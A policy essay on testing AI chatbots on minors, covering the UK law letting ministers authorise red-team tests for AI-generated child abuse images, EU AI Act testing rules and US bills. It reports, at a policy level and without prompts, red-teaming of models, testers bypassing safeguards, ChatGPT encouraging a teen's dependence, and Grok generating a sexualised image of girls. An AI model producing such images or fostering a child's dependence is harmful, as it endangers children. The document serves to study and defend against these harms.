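These tests show what a chatbot writes, which is enough to catch many failures. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to an account registered to a thirteen-year-old, OpenAI has a fault to fix, and testers can find it without exposing a child to the advice. The tests are also easy to repeat after each update.

These tests cannot establish how a chatbot's replies affect a child. An adult posing as a depressed teenager only records that the chatbot gave a hotline number, whereas a real teenager might call it, or might feel brushed off and close the app. The institute found that ChatGPT's replies became about half as long after the launch, but the reading level of its replies to the same prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Only testing with thirteen-year-olds could show whether a frightened child of that age understands the newer replies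 better or worse.

Emotional dependence is even harder to test with simulated minors. The institute's testers told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much, and the chatbot replied that they didn't have to stop. An expert can say that this reply is unwise, but a scripted test can't show whether hearing such replies for three months would make a child lonelier.

Car makers face a similar limit, but they can use crash-test dummies because researchers have related the forces on a dummy to injuries in real people. Researchers have done little of this work for chatbots. A modest first step would be to show a range of saved chatbot replies to teenagers who are not in crisis, with a parent's permission and the teenagers' own assent, and ask what they would do next. A review board could probably approve this as minimal risk if the researchers chose the replies carefully. The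 answers would help testers decide which features of a reply to count.

### Legal protection for outside testers

OpenAI's terms forbid unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to The Next Web. Google bans attempts to get around its safety filters, and Character.AI bans harmful and illegal content. Google and Character.AI said that they had not authorised Cannes or that it broke their rules, while OpenAI said only that it was looking into the matter. Read literally, OpenAI's terms would also forbid most of the tests by nonprofits and universities unless the company had agreed to them, so they treat a charity checking a promise made to parents the same as a competitor gathering data.

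In the United States, breaking a website's terms is mainly a matter of contract. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled in a case brought by researchers who wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. It concluded that violating a site's terms would not in itself be a crime under the main federal hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy refers to security flaws, and a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager may not count as one.

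A company can still close a tester's accounts or sue, and even a failed lawsuit can cost a small organisation more than its research did. In 2023, the social media company X sued a group then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly over how the group had collected data for its research. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed.

A sensible protection for testers would depend more on what they do than on who they are. It could cover those who use no more accounts than they need, promptly report serious faults to the company, keep dangerous prompts private, and do not use the replies to build a competing product. The Texas researchers published general patterns instead of the prompts that worked, and the institute let OpenAI check its draft for factual errors. Meta would not qualify because it told its rivals nothing.

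Companies could also provide official test accounts, which would spare their crisis reviewers false emergencies. But a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them better than everyone else's. An independent body could hold the list of test accounts and open it only if a reviewer was about to contact a parent or the emergency services. No such arrangement would protect testers from criminal law, and those who check whether a system will produce sexual images of children need a specific legal exemption.

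## The UK law allowing tests for child sexual abuse images

An AI developer in Britain generally can't prompt a model to check whether it will produce sexual images of children, because if it does, the test has created an illegal image. Testing what a chatbot tells a suicidal thirteen-year-old doesn't raise this problem, since an outsider can pose as the child. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to exempt testers they approve. By December ministers did not appear to have used this power.

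### Why the test is a crime

UK law treats a realistic AI-generated image much like a photograph. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. According to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a pseudo-photograph is an image that "appears to be a photograph", including one generated by AI. Possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child is a separate offence.

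Wanting to make a product safer does not in itself excuse making a child sexual abuse image. The law provides defences for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people who need to make an image to prevent or investigate crime. A developer might argue that safety testing prevents crime, but would have to persuade a court while facing a possible prison sentence. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for such images.

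The same law applies to charities. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) finds images of child sexual abuse online and gets them removed. Its analysts came across chatbot pages that displayed images of confirmed victims, but they could not test whether the chatbots had generated the images, because that was beyond the charity's "current legal remit", as the IWF (2026) told the government in May.

Offenders ignore these restrictions. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that they use dark web forums to discuss how "uncensored" new models are. They may therefore know more about a model's weaknesses than the company that built it. Companies may also face legal risk if they don't find those weaknesses. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) argues that providing a generative model can expose developers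 and researchers to criminal liability for what users make with it.

AI companies have published little about the indirect checks they use instead. One lawful check is to compare training data with the IWF's list of more than three million digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and remove any matches. This protects the children in those images from their further use, but it cannot show that the finished model cannot produce new ones. A company can also test how a model responds to lawful requests and infer how it would respond to unlawful ones, though the inference may be wrong.

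### What ministers can now authorise

The Crime and Policing Bill already included a power to authorise tests for child abuse images when the government announced a broader version on November 12, 2025. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April 29, 2026, and the power (sections 111 and 112) took effect on June 29. The power lets the Secretary of State (in practice, the responsible minister) make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences.

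The two permitted purposes are to investigate whether someone has built or adapted a system to create illegal material, and to test whether a system could be used to create it. The first covers models that offenders have adapted for abuse, and the second covers ordinary commercial products. Some of the offences concern written material, so testers could check whether a chatbot gives advice on grooming a child. Others concern extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

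| | Fixed by the Act | Left to regulations or ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Only those the Secretary of State authorises | Qualifications and the application process |
| Offences covered | A list for each part of the UK | Later changes to the list |
| Safeguards | None | Conditions on each authorisation |
| Breaches | No penalty | Suspension, withdrawal or a new offence punishable by a fine |
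| Cost | No fee | Fees to cover the government's costs |

In its announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government said it would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to carry out these tests. It also promised a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that would protect sensitive data and researchers' well-being and prevent illegal images from leaking. The IWF welcomed the plan and has said it is ready to do the testing.

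The Act allows ministers to set conditions but does not require them to. Hanson told the House of Lords that there would be "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). He also confirmed that both Houses would have to approve the regulations. Parliament could therefore reject weak safeguards, but members can't normally amend regulations.

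UK ministers left the details to regulations because the conditions would be technical and they might need to authorise new testers quickly, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a committee report. The committee accepted this reasoning but pointed out that the Scottish Parliament would have no formal say over regulations that change Scottish criminal law. The UK government must consult Scottish ministers but does not need their agreement.

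There is no public sign that ministers have made the regulations or authorised anyone. Until they do, a developer who tests for these images takes the same legal risk as in 2025. The Act also creates a separate offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to create abuse images, but that had not taken effect by August 2026 either.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The Act permits testing but does not require it. The IWF wants a law that makes developers test their models before release, and the children's charity NSPCC also called for compulsory testing, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. When an MP asked about a legal requirement in early 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

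The charities have a strong argument, because a careless company has little reason to apply for permission to find faults it would then have to fix. But the IWF wants tests to ensure that a system "cannot be adapted" to produce abuse images, and that standard would be very hard to meet. People can retrain any model that a company lets them download, and no test of the original can cover every later version. A duty to test the product as released, and to fix any faults found, would be easier to enforce.

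The effect of either approach would depend on where the images come from. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. Each report concerns a web page that may hold many images. The number of AI images and videos fell by about 14 per cent, from 6,459 to 5,560, but those in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. Over the whole of 2025, the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos, compared with 13 the year before.

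These figures don't show how many of the images came from mainstream products. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, many come from open-source models, though models marketed to the general public could also produce them. Testing by the big companies would help most against casual misuse of popular products and less against offenders who adapt their own models, although authorised testers could study those models and help investigators understand them.

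### Testers' legal risk in the United States

By contrast, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban in 2002 on images that merely appear to show children, because the ban covered images that were not obscene and involved no real child. Images that are obscene or show an identifiable child can still be criminal. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) examines these constitutional limits on prosecution, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses the resulting difference between American and British law.

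This gives testers less protection than it seems to, because they cannot know before an image appears whether it will show a recognisable child or whether a jury would find it obscene. Federal law offers a defence to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That defence might help someone who came across an image by accident, but it covers only possession, and a systematic test could easily produce more than two images.

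Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has called for a safe harbour, a law that protects responsible testers from prosecution. She repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated and shared an image of two girls in sexualised clothing. The girls appeared to be between 12 and 16. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reproduces a post from Grok's account admitting that this happened on December 28, 2025.

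Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes Pfefferkorn's argument that current laws "don't adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution" and that this frightens companies away from testing. She also wrote that companies like xAI could already do more. That seems right, since a company can filter requests to undress people without first generating an illegal image. A safe harbour would remove a legal risk that deters careful companies from testing and that careless companies can use as an excuse.

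Pfefferkorn compares AI testers to the security researchers whom the Justice Department's 2022 policy protects, as Newser reports. Both groups look for faults so that someone can fix them, but a security researcher can usually prove a flaw without creating anything that is illegal to own. The 2022 policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it, so a statute would protect testers better. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress to hold hearings on such a statute, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

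### The children in the images

The rules for research on children protect the children who take part. No child takes part in these tests, but the tests can still affect real children. A model may have been trained on photographs of abuse and may produce images that resemble the children in them. It may also produce the face of a child whose family posted a holiday picture. The IWF found a web page with links to adapted models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

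Neither assent nor parental permission can protect these children. Testers usually don't know who the children are, and tracing a victim to ask for agreement could cause distress. In some cases, the parent who would have to give permission is the abuser. Some victims are now adults and could decide for themselves, but a model's output doesn't identify the people it draws on.

If nobody tests the model, its users may discover the same fault and share the results. A few images that testers destroy immediately would probably do much less harm to the children concerned than many images in circulation. One could still object that nobody should ever run such a test, because making a sexual image of a child wrongs that child even if the tester deletes it a second later. This objection deserves weight, and a survivor might well share it.

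That argument justifies only as many images as the test needs. A single illegal image is enough to prove that a model has the fault, so testers should normally stop there instead of measuring how often it happens. After the company tries to fix the fault, testers need to check the model again. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no illegal images, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. More attempts would give more certainty, but they could also produce more illegal images if the fix had failed. The regulations could require testers to justify the size of each test in advance, never to use a real child's name or photograph, and to delete every illegal image as soon as they have recorded the result.

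The UK government could include someone who speaks for survivors in its expert group and have them comment on each application. This role could be partly modelled on the independent advocate whom American review boards can require for abused children. The announcement mentions experts in AI and child safety but not survivors.

Like section 407 of the American research rules, the scheme leaves the decision to a member of the government. But section 407 requires expert advice and public comment on each study, while the UK Act requires neither for an authorisation.

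### Licensing testers or exempting them all

A general exemption would protect anyone who made child sexual abuse images for genuine safety testing. It would be quick, and it would cover academics and small charities that a minister might overlook or find inconvenient. A general exemption based on the tester's conduct makes sense for tests of what chatbots say to simulated minors, which rarely produce anything illegal. With abuse images, however, any offender could claim in court to have been testing. Prosecutors could disprove many of these claims, but investigations would take longer, and more people would hold the images.

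Licensing avoids this because the police can check whether someone had permission before the test. It also lets the government inspect storage, require counselling for staff and withdraw permission after a breach. These advantages seem decisive for deliberate tests, mainly because the children in the images can't protect themselves by refusing.

But a licensing system can fail through delay or favouritism. If ministers authorised only the developers, each company would examine its own product, and outsiders would again have to rely on what the company chose to publish. Fees could also keep out smaller organisations. Ministers could reduce these problems by publishing their criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and authorising at least some testers who take no money from AI companies.

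Authorised testers would also need to report their results with context. A high count of harmful images may just mean that a company tested more thoroughly, as the industry group Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* points out. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by that count alone, they would penalise the companies that test most thoroughly.

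Many of the leading AI companies are American, and a British licence would not protect their staff in California from US prosecutors. Sending an illegal image from a London office to US headquarters could be a crime in both countries. A company could presumably do the tests in Britain and send headquarters only a written description of any faults, but a matching US law would be simpler.

Licensing also does not protect people who produce an illegal image by accident. Some of the contractors who tested conversations for Meta by posing as teenagers feared that they had done this. They would not have had a licence, since they weren't looking for such images. A narrow exemption could cover people in their position if they stop the test, report the image promptly and keep no copy.

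## The EU AI Act's rules for testing on people in real conditions

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates some tests of AI systems on people, including children, in real conditions. Under Articles 60 and 61, a company needs an authority's approval and each subject's informed consent before it runs such a test. But these rules cover only "high-risk" systems that are not yet on the market, which excludes most chatbots and nearly all A/B tests.

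An AI system can be high-risk for one of two reasons. Its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in fields such as education, employment and migration. Or it may be part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that is covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I. A system in such a product is high-risk, roughly speaking, if its failure could endanger people and the product needs an outside check before sale.

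Real-world testing is the temporary trial of an AI system on people outside a laboratory before the company places it on the market. If the company follows the procedure, the trial does not count as a launch and can start before the system meets all the high-risk requirements. The lawmakers wanted to speed up development while protecting the people involved, according to the European Commission's *Recital 141*. A company can also test inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises a new system's development, but the law firm Taylor Wessing warns that taking part can be very complex.

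### How a company gets approval

The company first writes a real-world testing plan, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. The plan describes the test's aims and methods, where and how long it will run, who it will involve and how the company will monitor it. The company then submits the plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where it wants to test. This national body checks whether products comply with the law.

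If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. In countries whose law does not provide for tacit approval, the company has to wait for a decision. An American review board's failure to answer never counts as approval either. The 30-day deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but a test on children could go ahead because an understaffed authority never read the plan.

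The company must also register the test in an EU database and have qualified people oversee it. If a school or employer will use the system during the test, the company must tell it everything relevant to its decision to take part, and the two must agree in writing who is responsible for what. The test can last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six without a second approval if it notifies the authority and explains why.

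Article 60 leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require, but does not add one. The authority is independent of the company, unlike the internal panels at Facebook and Google DeepMind, but it usually checks products, and the article does not require it to consult anyone who knows about children.

### Consent, withdrawal and harm

*Article 61* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that subjects learn the following before they agree to a test: its nature and aims, any "possible inconvenience", its conditions and duration, their right to refuse or withdraw, how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. The company must date and document their consent. The list mentions inconvenience but not risks. However, the Act's definition of informed consent requires the company to explain everything relevant to the decision, which presumably includes risks.

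Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data. Consent is required except in law enforcement tests that would be impossible if subjects were asked for it. These tests must not have any negative effect on the subjects.

The system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must also be reversible. This requirement works for a score or a ranking, which a person can ignore, but it would work much less well for a chatbot, because nobody can undo the fright a conversation has already caused a child.

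The company must report any serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. It must also reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. Authorities can make unannounced inspections, and Article 76 lets them suspend or end a test. The company is liable for any damage under existing EU and national law, so an injured subject still has to win a case under those rules.

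### How the Act protects children

The Act's specific protection for children in these tests is one condition in Article 60, which requires that subjects who belong to vulnerable groups "due to their age or disability, are appropriately protected". The condition does not define appropriate protection, limit the risk, set risk tiers like those in Subpart D or require the company to test on adults first. It also leaves out people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as poverty or a recent bereavement.

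Article 61 also does not specify who consents for a child. It mentions a subject's legal representative only as someone who may receive a copy of the consent form. Article 60 lets a representative withdraw a subject "as appropriate", which suggests that a parent could also give consent. It does not settle whether a fifteen-year-old could decide alone to join or leave a test.

The EU already had a much clearer model in its Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, which governs trials of medicines. Article 32 of that regulation deals with minors.

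| | AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Clinical Trials Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents for a child | Not stated | The child's legal representative |
| What the child learns | The same as any other subject | Information suited to the child's age and maturity, from staff trained or experienced in working with children |
| The child's refusal | No specific rule | Binding if the child can form an opinion and assess the information |
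| Reason for using children | None required | The condition occurs only in minors, or the trial is essential to confirm other results |
| Limit on risk | None stated | A direct benefit that outweighs the risk, or minimal risk and burden with some benefit to similar children |
| Payment | No rule | Only expenses and lost earnings |

The AI Act and the Clinical Trials Regulation define informed consent in very similar words, but only the Clinical Trials Regulation's definition adds that, for minors, it means authorisation by a representative. Lawmakers may have wanted to leave consent for minors under the AI Act to national rules on legal capacity. If so, the requirements could differ from country to country.

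Data protection law does not fill the gap. It lets each EU country choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to an online service using their data, but Recital 141 of the AI Act treats consent to a test as separate from consent to data processing. A fifteen-year-old's valid consent to data processing would therefore not necessarily count as consent to the test.

Some of the medical rules would not make sense here. For example, software that ranks school applications has to be tested on school applicants, few of whom will benefit directly from the trial. But naming the person who consents, explaining the test in a way a child can follow and respecting the child's refusal would be a small burden on companies.

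### The 2026 amendments

Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, extended it to high-risk systems in products covered by Section A of Annex I, which include toys, medical devices, lifts and radio equipment.

Article 60 covers a talking toy's chatbot only if the chatbot is high-risk. Under the amended Act, AI used only for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A maker could argue that a teddy bear's chatbot only entertains, but a regulator could answer that it endangers a child if it tells a four-year-old to climb out of a window. Even if the chatbot is a safety component, it is high-risk only if the toy is of a kind that needs an outside check before sale, and many toys do not. If the chatbot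 is not high-risk, the company can test it on children without Article 60 approval.

The Medical Devices Regulation sets conditions for clinical investigations on minors that closely resemble those for medicine trials, and Article 60 of the AI Act does not override them. If a therapy chatbot counts as a medical device, a trial with depressed teenagers would therefore be subject to much better rules than the AI Act alone provides.

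The amendments moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also covers vehicles and aircraft. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of these products under national frameworks. The frameworks must include the conditions on consent and vulnerable people, but they need not require the system's outputs to be reversible, presumably because some actions, such as a car braking, can't be undone.

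The amendments also concern the kind of testing that Britain plans to license, which checks whether AI systems can generate child sexual abuse images. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems meant to generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that foreseeably generate it and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble says the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence, so a tester's protection still depends on the country.

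### Dates, missing details and tests so far

Article 60 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But the amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and until August 2, 2028, for the products in Annex I.

This leaves a gap of 16 months in which a company that wants to try admissions software on pupils before launch needs approval and consent, while one that simply sells the software to schools does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. If the first unit reaches the market before December 2027, the maker can keep selling the same type without meeting those requirements until it significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Meyer's complaint that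 people overlook untested launches applies well here.

The Act also requires the Commission to specify what a testing plan must contain, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government page. There is no public sign that the Commission had done so by December 2026, although it published a separate regulation on sandboxes on November 11, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen*. The rules on testing plans would be a natural place to explain "appropriately protected", for example by requiring every plan that involves children to identify who will consent and list the risks the company has ruled out.

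No test registered or approved under Article 60 appears to have become public. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, only the authorities and the Commission can see the registrations unless the company agrees to publish them, so there may have been tests that the public doesn't know about. In August 2026 the front page of the database, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, still carried the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". The secrecy protects companies' unreleased products, but it also prevents parents and researchers from checking how authorities treat tests on children. The Commission could publish each test's purpose, the subjects' ages and the safeguards without revealing much about the product.

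### A school-admissions system tried on 15-year-olds

Suppose a company has built software that ranks applicants to upper secondary schools. Before launch, it wants to test the software for four months on 400 fifteen-year-olds applying to three schools.

Article 60 applies because deciding who gets into a school is one of the education uses in Annex III, and the software is not yet on the market. The company would send its plan to the national authority, register the test, sign agreements with the schools and obtain informed consent. If the company had built the software on its own general-purpose AI model, it would presumably need approval from the AI Office instead of the national authority. The AI Office is the Commission body that now supervises such systems.

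The Act does not say who consents, so it would be more cautious to ask both the pupil and a parent. Pupils may still feel pressured, because the request involves the schools they hope to attend. Someone outside the schools could collect the answers without telling admissions staff who refused.

The requirement for reversible outputs can be hard to meet. If a school gives its last place to one pupil because of the ranking, it can't reverse that decision without taking the place away. It would be better for staff to make every decision without seeing the ranking, and for the company to compare their decisions with it afterwards. Nobody would lose a place because of the software, and a pupil could withdraw from the test without affecting anyone else.

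If the company ran the software only on last year's stored applications, Article 60 would probably not apply, because nobody would be taking part in a test. The Act excludes testing before launch unless it takes place in real-world conditions, according to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. Data protection law would still apply to the applications.

Some AI tutors might come under the same part of Annex III, which also covers systems that evaluate what pupils have learned and use the results to steer their lessons. According to the law firm Arendt, the Commission consulted until July 23, 2026, on draft guidelines about which systems are high-risk.

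### A companion chatbot's A/B test after launch

Suppose a company already offers a companion chatbot to users aged thirteen and over. For a month, it gives 5 per cent of its European users a version with a warmer personality and measures how long they talk to it.

Article 60 does not apply to the experiment, for two independent reasons. First, companion chatbots are normally not high-risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives "AI social companions" as an example of systems with transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI. Second, the chatbot is already on the market, and Article 60 covers only testing before then. The company therefore does not need the authority's approval or the teenagers' consent under Article 60.

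Article 60 covers high-risk systems only until they are on the market. If the admissions company later ran an A/B test on its customers' applicants, it would not need the applicants' consent under Article 61. It would still have to follow the Act's rules on risk management and monitoring once those rules apply, and a substantial change to the software could require a new conformity assessment.

A companion chatbot can be high-risk in unusual cases. For example, one designed to infer users' emotions from their voices might count as an emotion recognition system, which Annex III lists. The Act defines such systems by their use of biometric data, so a chatbot that guesses a user's mood from typed messages would not count. Article 60 would cover tests of the voice chatbot only before its launch.

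### The ban on exploiting age

Article 5 of the AI Act does apply to the companion chatbot. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, even if the company does not intend this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

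The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a game that uses AI to work out each child's preferences and then offers unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. An AI companion that learned to make lonely teenagers feel guilty about logging off could also fall under the ban. A companion with a slightly warmer tone probably would not, even if the change increased use by a few minutes a day, because a regulator would have to show that it materially distorted users' behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm.

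The ban is hard to apply to A/B tests because a company often runs the test before anyone knows whether the new version is harmful. The ban does not require the company to find out, and a company that measures only time spent may never collect evidence of harm. But if the results show that distressed teenagers stay longest and sleep least, the company will struggle to defend keeping that version.

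### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, protects minors more directly. Article 28 requires online platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them.

Article 28 may not cover the companion chatbot, however, because it applies to online platforms, which this law defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. A social network with a built-in chatbot qualifies, and an app where users publish their own characters for others to talk to probably does too. A chatbot that only holds private conversations probably doesn't. Article 28 also generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, which would include the makers of many new companion apps.

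The Commission published guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act in July 2025. They advise platforms to review the risks to minors, turn off by default any features that encourage excessive use, and add safeguards around built-in chatbots. They also advise that systems that recommend content to children rely more on what children say they want than on how they behave. This advice would count against using time spent as the main measure in an A/B test on teenagers. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies.

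Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks, including those to minors and to mental well-being, every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The company writes these assessments itself, as it does a data protection impact assessment. The Commission can require platforms to explain how they test their algorithms. In 2026, the European Union made the risk assessments the first step in reviewing AI systems built into these platforms, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

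In one case the Commission did get a company to withdraw a feature it had released in stages. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching and liking videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, especially the risk of addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The provider of a companion app with fewer than 45 million users would not have had to do that assessment.

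## US bills to ban or review product research on minors

The EU's rules on consent to testing stop applying once a product is on the market, which is when companies run most of their A/B tests. Members of the US Congress have proposed three ways to handle such tests. The Stop Profiling Youth and Kids (SPY Kids) Act would ban most product research on minors. The DETOUR Act would allow behavioural experiments on users who consent, if a review board approves. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would leave the decision to companies but have the FTC advise them. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

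### What the three bills would require

The House passed the SPY Kids Act on June 29, 2026, as part of a larger package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), or KIDS Act. The SPY Kids Act would prohibit a platform from conducting "market or product-focused research" on anyone it knows to be under 17. The exceptions are research "used solely to improve the privacy, security, transparency, or safety" of the platform and research the platform needs to comply with federal or state law.

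The bill does not define market or product-focused research. An A/B test that compares how long teenagers use two versions of a feed seems clearly to qualify. A check on whether a new version crashes more often on teenagers' phones might also qualify, since reliability is not one of the permitted purposes. The bill does not restrict the use of personal information when the sole purpose is to measure how content performs. Congress presumably meant this to protect ordinary counting, but a platform could argue that it also covers showing two groups of teenagers different videos and counting the views.

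Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Much of the bill concerns designs that trick people into giving up their data. It would also stop online services with more than 100 million monthly users from dividing those users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Accepting the general terms of service would not count as consent, nor would the agreement of a child under 13.

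The DETOUR Act would require a company to tell its users and the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. The company would also have to set up a review board with the power to approve, change or reject all its behavioural research, whatever the purpose. It would register the board with the FTC, which would write rules to keep such boards independent.

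KOSA as introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 has a short section on market research. It would have the FTC publish guidance for platforms that want to study minors, including a standard consent form and recommended practices for different ages. A platform could ignore the guidance without breaking the law.

| | SPY Kids Act, as passed by the House | DETOUR Act | Senate KOSA, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
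| Companies | Social platforms built around users' own content | Online services with over 100 million monthly users | Mainly social media, games, messaging and video services |
| Tests to increase engagement | Banned on known minors | Allowed with consent and approval | Allowed |
| Tests to improve safety | Allowed | Allowed with consent and approval | Allowed |
| Consent | Cannot make a banned test lawful | Required from each user | Recommended in guidance |
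| Review beforehand | None | A board that can refuse | None |

### How the SPY Kids text changed

The first version, a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Profiling Youth and Kids Act* (2025) dated November 20, 2025, banned research on children under 13 and allowed it on teenagers if a parent gave verifiable consent. It had no exception for safety, so a platform could not have tested a better way for ten-year-olds to report a predator, and would have needed parental consent to test one on fifteen-year-olds. It also defined a teen as someone "over the age of 13", so a strict reader could argue that thirteen-year-olds had no protection.

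The bill's sponsor, Miller-Meeks (2025), wrote in *Ending Big Techs Exploitation of Our Kids*, a newsletter to her Iowa constituents, that platforms should not study children for commercial gain, "especially without parental oversight". A December 9 document by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Markup on December 11, 2025* (2025), still described the bill in its original form.

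By March 3, 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026) had applied a single ban to everyone under 17, added the exceptions for safety and legal compliance, and removed parental consent. These changes loosened the rules for safety research but tightened them for all other research. For example, a parent could no longer consent to a sixteen-year-old joining a paid study of a new photo-editing tool. This is a little odd, because another part of the KIDS Act would let teenagers consent to the collection of their data from the age of 14, according to the Office of Rep. Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section*.

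The House also narrowed the bill's override of state law. The November draft would have overridden any state law that "relates to" the bill. The March text still overrode state rules on platforms' product research on minors. That would probably have included Maryland's requirement of board review, at least where it applies to such research. The version that the House passed in June dropped the clause on product research and would leave Maryland's law in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the package overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and preserves those that protect minors more.

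### Why the ban leaves out most chatbots

The ban applies only to a "covered platform", which must meet all five conditions. The public can use it. Its users can create usernames that others can search for and follow, or reach in a similar way. Its main purpose is sharing user-generated content. It has at least one feature that encourages minors to spend more time on it, such as autoplay or push alerts. And it uses personal information for advertising, marketing or recommendations.

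ChatGPT seems to fail the test of purpose, because people use it mainly to get answers from a model, not to see other users' posts. Most companion chatbots would fail it too, and many have no usernames to search for. OpenAI could therefore repeat its April 2025 A/B test on accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds without breaking the SPY Kids Act.

Snapchat probably meets the five conditions, and the ban covers any product research on a platform's users, so it would presumably cover tests of My AI. The same experiment on the same teenager, perhaps with the same underlying model, could be illegal inside a social app and legal in a standalone chatbot app. A service where users publish their own AI characters would be a borderline case, because its lawyers could argue that people come to talk to the characters, while a regulator could argue that they come for what other users have made.

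The KIDS Act has a separate title on chatbots, so inattention to them is an unlikely reason for the omission. That title would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, show a crisis hotline when a minor mentions suicide, and have policies to advise a break after three hours of continuous use. It would not require providers to test any of these measures before release, and it does not limit their experiments.

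The package's audit requirement has the same gap. Each covered platform would need a yearly independent audit, starting within 18 months of enactment. The auditor would have to describe any process the platform has for evaluating how its design features affect minors. That would be useful, since outsiders currently learn about such processes mostly from leaks and lawsuits. But the description would go to the FTC, and the platform could leave it out of the report it must publish. A chatbot company that is not a covered platform would need no audit.

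### What a platform has to know

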